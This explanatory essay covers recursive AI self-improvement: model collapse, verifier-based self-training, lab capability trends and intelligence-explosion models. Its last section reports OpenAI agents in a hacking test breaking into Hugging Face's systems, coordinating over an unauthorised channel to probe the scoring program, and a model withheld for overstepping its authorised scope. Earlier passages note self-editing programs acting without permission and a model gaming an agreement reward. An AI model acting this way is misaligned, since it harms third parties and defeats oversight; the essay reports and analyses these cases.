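The original suite here includes tests for the new rules. Rerunning it on the stored programs was enough to find a correct one in every history, often without writing any new code. The independent tests combined events in new ways, and a few programs that passed the suite still acted without permission in these tests. Refreshing scores corrects the choice between programs whose test results differ, but it can't detect a fault that no test covers.

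It also matters which program gets the new test, because a self-improving system chooses separately which program to edit and which to run. In the 72 histories, retesting only the program about to be edited left just as many unsafe programs running as before. Retesting the program about to run removed all of them on the original suite, even when the system was still editing an unsafe program.

A system can also detect a failure and keep using the program that failed. Many loops keep the current program if no proposed replacement passes the tests. This is reasonable when the current program works, but if it has failed too, the loop keeps a program that has already been found unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original program made all 14 safe.

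Going back to the original also helped with repairs. Three weaker editors had six rounds to fix 42 programs that had failed. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the editors worked from the failed program, compared with one when they worked from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger editors repaired most of the failures from either starting point.

Systems could optimise their programs safely. In the largest experiment, those that ran the full tests from the start, or returned to an earlier program that still passed them, ended with fully correct programs that used over 43 per cent fewer computing resources than the originals. That figure excludes testing, which can use more resources than the optimisation saves if a program is in use only briefly. The tasks were artificial, every history began with a correct program, and people supplied the rules and the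 tests. An agent that wrote its own tests would have to notice that delegated permissions had made the old tests incomplete.

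## Models trained on their own output

The coding agents kept the edits that passed their tests and left the model's parameters fixed. A system can also change its parameters by training on text, games or solutions it has produced. This looks like a natural use for extra compute because human text is limited and a model with twice the compute can write twice as much. Whether the next model is better or worse depends mostly on what checks the output before or during training.

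### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when models are trained on unchecked model output. They further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

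The researchers measured each model's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text did worse on real articles but still learned part of the task. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

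The writing deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about church architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models lost rare cases and produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability. They also added errors of their own, producing some text that the first model would never have produced. The method of generation probably contributed to the loss of rare cases, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so favoured common text from the start.

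Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. A model that learns only from that sample can't pass the fact on.

### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest version of collapse needs no neural network. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. A program draws 100 samples and fits a new bell curve to them, using their average as the centre and their average squared distance from that centre as the variance. It then draws 100 new samples from the fitted curve and repeats the process.

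The fitted centre is always at least as close to the samples as the true centre is, in terms of squared distance, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. With *n* samples, it is too small by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n* on average, or 0.99 here. The expected variance after *t* generations is therefore

0.99^t,

which is about 0.37 after 100 generations. In the original data, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. In a curve with a variance of 0.37 and the same centre, only one in 1.4 million lies that far out.

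A typical run has a variance of about 0.13, which is lower than the average across runs because a few runs that stayed wide raise the average. The centre of the distribution also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Drawing 200 samples per generation instead of 100 halves the rate of shrinkage, so the expected variance takes 200 generations to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. With 100 samples, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance stays at 1 because a few very wide runs balance many narrow ones, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

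Larger scale may not slow the damage when neural networks train on their own output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made the damage worse.

### Keeping the old data

In these experiments, each generation's output mostly or entirely replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added the new data to the old instead. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. The loss rose over the generations when generated stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. A larger dataset of purely generated stories slowed the rise in loss without stopping it, so the extra volume alone couldn't explain the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories,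 so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human writing.

They also analysed a simple model that fits a straight line to noisy data. When new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error. When data accumulate, the *i*-th batch makes up 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

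| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. But it never falls below 1, so in this model accumulation limits the damage without producing improvement. In the image experiments, networks that generated faces kept getting worse even with accumulated data, though much more slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

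Part of the later dispute was about what "model collapse" meant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of a face generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, expect synthetic text on the web to make models lose rare cases but not to fail catastrophically. They say it is unclear how many rare cases models will lose, or how quickly.

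In one calculation, each model simply copies the frequencies in its data, and the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy, a measure of the data's variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But a fact that appears only once in the data could vanish in the first generation.

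Work in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) returned to the bell curve, this time with accumulated data and a program that can't tell real samples from synthetic ones. If the program starts with 100 real samples and everything added later is synthetic, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of the true value. If each new batch contains any fixed share of real data, the fit eventually converges on the true curve, though it may do so very slowly. With equal-sized batches that are 90 per cent synthetic, halving the squared error in the curve's centre takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when most of the data are real.

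*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating real and synthetic data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, if that other model gets its information from stable sources. Synthetic text can therefore be harmless, and the danger comes when models lose even indirect access to reliable data.

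### Why AlphaZero improved

AlphaZero, the game-playing program whose method Jones used for Hex, learned entirely from its own games and became superhuman. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, who described it in 2018, gave it only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. The program combined a neural network with a tree search, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of each game.

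In chess, AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook a 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero trained on its own moves, but the rules of the game determined who won. If the network overrated a bad move, it lost games with that move, and training lowered its estimate. The bell-curve program has no such correction, because it never compares its samples with the original curve. But even with perfect rules, training corrects only the mistakes that come up in play, as the ring attack on KataGo suggests.

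### What a verifier adds

A simple calculation shows when training on one's own answers should help. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the next model reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions. Each round then changes the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) to

new odds = (t/f) × old odds.

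With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time would reach 69 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after two. If *t* and *f* are equal, the verifier supplies no information and accuracy doesn't change. If *f* is larger than *t*, accuracy falls. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Rad and colleagues of a similar threshold in reinforcement learning.

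The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. If the same wrong answers pass every time, the first round removes all the other wrong answers and later rounds remove nothing more, so the model stays at 69 per cent. An imperfect verifier limits training in the same way that it limits choosing among a model's attempts.

A small amount of outside information can be enough. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, but a single outside check in the third round restarted the models' progress. Nobody has established how much outside checking a self-training system needs.

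### Models that set their own problems

Training with a verifier can still run out of useful problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one language model write programming problems and solve them. In one type of problem, the model had to predict a program's output, and a Python interpreter ran the program to get the right answer. The model earned rewards both for solving problems and for writing ones it could solve only some of the time. Larger models gained more from this method. Average scores on outside tests of coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

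*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a weaker verifier to train a model on mathematics problems. One copy of the model sets problems and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, but as the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of correct answers in the key fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Training on the majority answer can make a model give its usual answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong.

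Pu and colleagues investigated why such systems collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to predict the output of programs that it wrote itself. An optional filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training set only if it worked and gave the same output both times. They rewarded an answer either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with the model's other 15 answers.

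| Filter on new problems | Reward for answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | 71% |
| On | Agreement | 67% |
| Off | Real output | Below 1% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% |

The model had started at about 14 per cent. With the filter off and agreement as the reward, it learned to give the same answer every time, which earned the maximum reward even though the answer was almost always wrong. With the filter off, even the real output did not help, because many of the programs had no single correct output. Some, for example, depended on the arbitrary order in which Python stores certain data.

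The 67 per cent result may still fit the rule that a loop needs outside information. The reward never used the right answers, but the filter supplied information about which problems made sense. The model may also have already known how to solve many of these problems and needed only to learn to do so reliably.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to detect. Accuracy was still 65 per cent when the filter let through 20 per cent of the faulty programs, but it fell to 0.4 per cent when the filter let through 40 per cent. Even then, the average over a wider range of tasks stayed slightly above its starting level, so someone watching only that average would have missed the collapse. The clearest early warning came from the training data, where agreement among the model's answers began to exceed their accuracy when the filter let through only 5 per cent of the faulty programs.

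Learning also stopped when the filter worked perfectly. The model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised on old problems, and stalled after about 440. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of its new problems were entering the training set. Loosening the filter didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest bringing in problems from outside. Chen and colleagues also report that models settle on a small range of problems that earn rewards.

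An accurate verifier doesn't guarantee stable training. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which a coding model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero, even though the reward correctly identified which programs worked. Two standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier state didn't prevent the collapse.

### SEAL and forgetting

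*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method developed at MIT in which a model writes the material for its own updates. The model reads a passage and writes notes about what follows from it. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters using the passage and the notes, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. If its answers improve, further training makes it more likely to write notes of that kind.

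The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

After SEAL training, the small model learned about as much from its own notes as from those of a much larger model. Questions about each passage served as the verifier, so someone has to supply them. The method is also slow, because evaluating each set of notes requires training a copy of the model on them and then testing it, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

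When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell, though it didn't break down completely. The same parameters store old and new knowledge, and the reward depended only on the latest passage, so nothing in training protected what the model had learned from earlier ones. Even small losses would add up over a long series of updates. If each update destroyed 5 per cent of what remained from an early passage, 36 per cent would be left after 20 updates and 13 per cent after 40.

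Zweiger and colleagues suggested penalising updates that lower scores on earlier tasks. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts caused less forgetting than training it to imitate supplied answers, because it changed the model's behaviour less. Chen and colleagues describe other methods that replay old material during training, or that collect experience in the context and transfer it to the parameters during a periodic "sleep" phase.

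In each round of the method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the model writes new questions, a strong verified source answers them, and training restarts from the same original model with all the data collected so far. Updates can't overwrite earlier ones because they don't build on each other, but the amount of training grows quickly. After 100 equal batches, the system would have trained on the equivalent of 5,050 batches instead of 100, so an AI using this method would need more compute.

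## The leading AI laboratories, 2024 to 2026

The AI industry is the largest case of repeated doubling. Its leading laboratories have increased their training compute about fivefold each year, which is a little over two doublings. They have also changed their data, training methods and model designs, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress came from compute.

### Forty points in three and a half years

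No single exam can compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026, because recent models score close to full marks on tests on which GPT-4 did poorly. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), giving more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. In theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. However, developers can train for well-known benchmarks, which would make some models look better than they are.

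In its September 2026 edition, Epoch AI scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2 (125.8 in an earlier edition). OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. On a separate page, Epoch gives a score of 167 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest chat model at the time, came out two months after o1 but scored five points lower. So the rate of progress more than doubled when reasoning training arrived, and it doesn't seem to have risen again since. A straight line fitted to the leading reasoning models up to June 2026 predicts a score of 165.3 for the day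 Astra's release began, with a 90 per cent interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which is close to the middle of that interval.

### What one doubling was worth

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, compute doubles about 2.3 times a year. If compute growth alone caused a rise of 14 or 15 points a year, each doubling would add about 6 points.

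That overstates the effect of compute, because algorithms also improved. The compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds a year, a rate Cunningham and colleagues also assume. Counting this as a further threefold increase in compute gives 3.9 doublings a year and about 4 points per doubling. Another estimate puts the efficiency gain at tenfold a year, which would leave about 2.5 points per doubling.

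These figures are only illustrative, because developers don't publish the training compute of closed 2026 models. If that compute grew less than fivefold, each doubling would have been worth more.

Meta's open Llama models allow a cleaner comparison, because Meta trained different sizes on about the same amount of text. Training compute therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The scores below come from Epoch's table.

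| Comparison | Doublings of compute | ECI gain | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 3.3 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 3.1 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The last two rows suggest diminishing returns, but the margins of error are wide, especially for the smallest models. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 4.5 points per doubling, fitted across many models. Most of these estimates lie between 2.5 and 6 points, or two to five months of progress at the recent rate. A laboratory that doubled its training compute and changed nothing else would probably get a noticeably better model, and competitors would match it within half a year.

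Some large gains needed very little extra training compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, using a comparatively short run of reinforcement learning, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. R1 also writes much longer answers, so it uses more inference compute. Later models have improved while using less inference compute. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of model ability while writing about a third as many tokens per task.

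### From minutes to days of work

To measure a model's ability, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this 50 per cent time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

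METR's January figures implied that models' horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but a correction in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute among others, are closer to four months. The ECI implies a similar rate. When Epoch launched the index, it noticed that a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

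If that correspondence still holds, doubling the training compute makes the longest task a model can manage at least 40 per cent longer. Fogelson and colleagues calculated an increase of only 11 per cent, but they left out the extra training that laboratories use to help models finish long tasks. The models behind the Epoch correspondence also differed in that training, so the correspondence probably overstates the effect of compute.

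A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so the figure doesn't show that it could replace a worker for two days. If failures came at a constant rate, the model would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 5 hours and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 14 minutes. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much office work lacks. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they no longer give reliable results for the strongest models.

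### When each doubling speeds up the next

So far, people have organised and paid for every doubling. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI taking over the research, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which the hardware stays fixed. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the total never exceeds 8 months. The example is Yudkowsky's 1996 series with an allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

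In general, suppose software quality grows as the cumulative amount of research raised to the power *r*. Doubling the quality then means multiplying the cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

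| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Even with *r* = 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first ten months, so a feedback loop that slows over time could still change a lot early on. For any *r* above 1, the formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because there must be some limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. *r* would fall towards zero as software approached that limit, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

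### What is the value of *r*?

Forethought estimated *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research behind it. Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out improvements made after training and abilities that no earlier system had.

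It then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made their past discoveries while computing power was growing fast, and some of those discoveries may have depended on bigger experiments. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 29 per cent less time. Both adjustments were largely judgement, so the evidence doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

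The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, arguing in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that an intelligence explosion will occur is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, and one slow part of the process to hold up the rest. He also points out that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

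Thorstad's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But there were roughly 20 doublings in between, so each took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before, which gives an *r* of about 5. Forethought reports an *r* of 5 to 7 for hardware. Ideas can therefore get harder to find for decades without *r* falling below 1.

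The objection about slow steps is stronger. The largest models take months to train, and if every generation of AI needed three months of training, progress could not go faster than one generation per quarter, however clever the researchers were. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky implied a similar limit. Forethought replies that better algorithms can shorten training too. For instance, a thirtyfold gain in efficiency could allow a run that takes a third of the time with ten times the effective compute. AI researchers could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This might work, but any efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model.

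### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to measure the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their model this happens when

r × f × 6.5 > 1,

where *f* is the proportional gain in research output from one extra ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. They set *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if each ECI point raises research output by at least 15 per cent.

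Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

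Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the average return of 9 per cent would exceed it. If *r* were 0.7, the threshold would be 22 per cent. The recent return could also be higher than the average. If one of the two doublings of productivity that make up the fourfold gain came in the last 5 of the 16 points, the return would be 15 per cent for each of those points. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising, and METR (2026) reports in a note on the paper that two of them cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

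The threshold would be hard to detect in advance by comparing one model with the next. Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7 according to Cunningham and colleagues, and 1.8 points higher in Epoch's September table, but both scores have margins of error of about 2 points either way.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number for the effect of one improvement on the next development cycle. Self-improvement still speeds up research when this number is below the threshold of 1. At 0.5, an improvement leads to another half its size, then one a quarter its size, and so on, which doubles the total effect. At 1.1, each cycle's effect is 10 per cent larger than the last, so the effect takes about seven cycles to double. A laboratory could therefore enter a self-amplifying period well before anyone noticed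 an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, since developers keep adding chips and staff.

### What could stop the loop

A real acceleration might be brief. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45 per cent, and even reducing its compute to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will be better at some parts of research than others, especially where results are easy to check. AI might become very good at optimising code and doing mathematics without improving as much at less well-defined work.

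New algorithms may also need new hardware. One study found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas work only at a larger scale, a system with fixed hardware would eventually run out of improvements it could use, and doubling the hardware would give it more to find. But laboratories may have found such ideas because they were planning for larger models, in which case researchers with fixed hardware would look for different ones.

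AI can already help double its own hardware by earning money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which laboratories spend on more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower. The loop also depends on people outside the laboratories. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

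*Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. Tom Davidson, who also worked on the Forethought report, had earlier modelled how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, a more sceptical post, his median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, which includes both sudden and fairly gradual change.

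### What the laboratories say about their own research

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared people's decisions about AI research with those of its models, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, point out that they don't translate easily into research progress. Engineers can write more code than a project needs, and a large increase in coding agent use shows only that OpenAI finds the agents worth paying for.

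In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. However, the company has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, the rest would still take 74 per cent of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work. It could also speed up research by running studies that people would never have had time for, but experiments need compute. By one estimate, experiments and other work outside the final training runs used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and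 development compute in 2024. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is therefore more informative than the 26 per cent figure itself. If the rise continued, the remaining human work could shrink quickly, and the same calculation would give much larger speedups.

### How the strongest systems fail

The best models still make ordinary mistakes. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 92 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Astra, a newer model, was more reliable. It answered more questions correctly and gave a wrong answer on 51 per cent of the rest.

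In a much more serious failure in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI found a week later that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it published a technical report in August. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

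This looks like goal-directed failure. Hundreds of agents cooperated for about three days on something OpenAI did not want, and they were competent enough to succeed. An erratic system would have been more likely to scatter its efforts, as the vending-machine agents did. But the goal seems to have been narrow, like that of Eurisko's rule H59, which raised its own score without any plan. Nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that the agents sought power or money for its own sake.

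It also happened only once, and about 500 agents did not join in. OpenAI would have to repeat the test safely many times to find out how consistently agents go after the scoring program.

The incident also weakens the case for majority voting as a remedy for erratic errors, because a vote works best if the copies of a model make their mistakes independently. If the copies can exchange messages, one copy's bad idea can spread to hundreds of others, and doubling the number of copies might not add any independent checks.

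In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This failure is harder to classify, because a model might overstep its permissions whenever they prevent it from finishing a task, which would be goal-directed, or it might do so unpredictably and without a consistent purpose. The first kind of model might behave well if its permissions covered everything the task required, but the second would still be unsafe.
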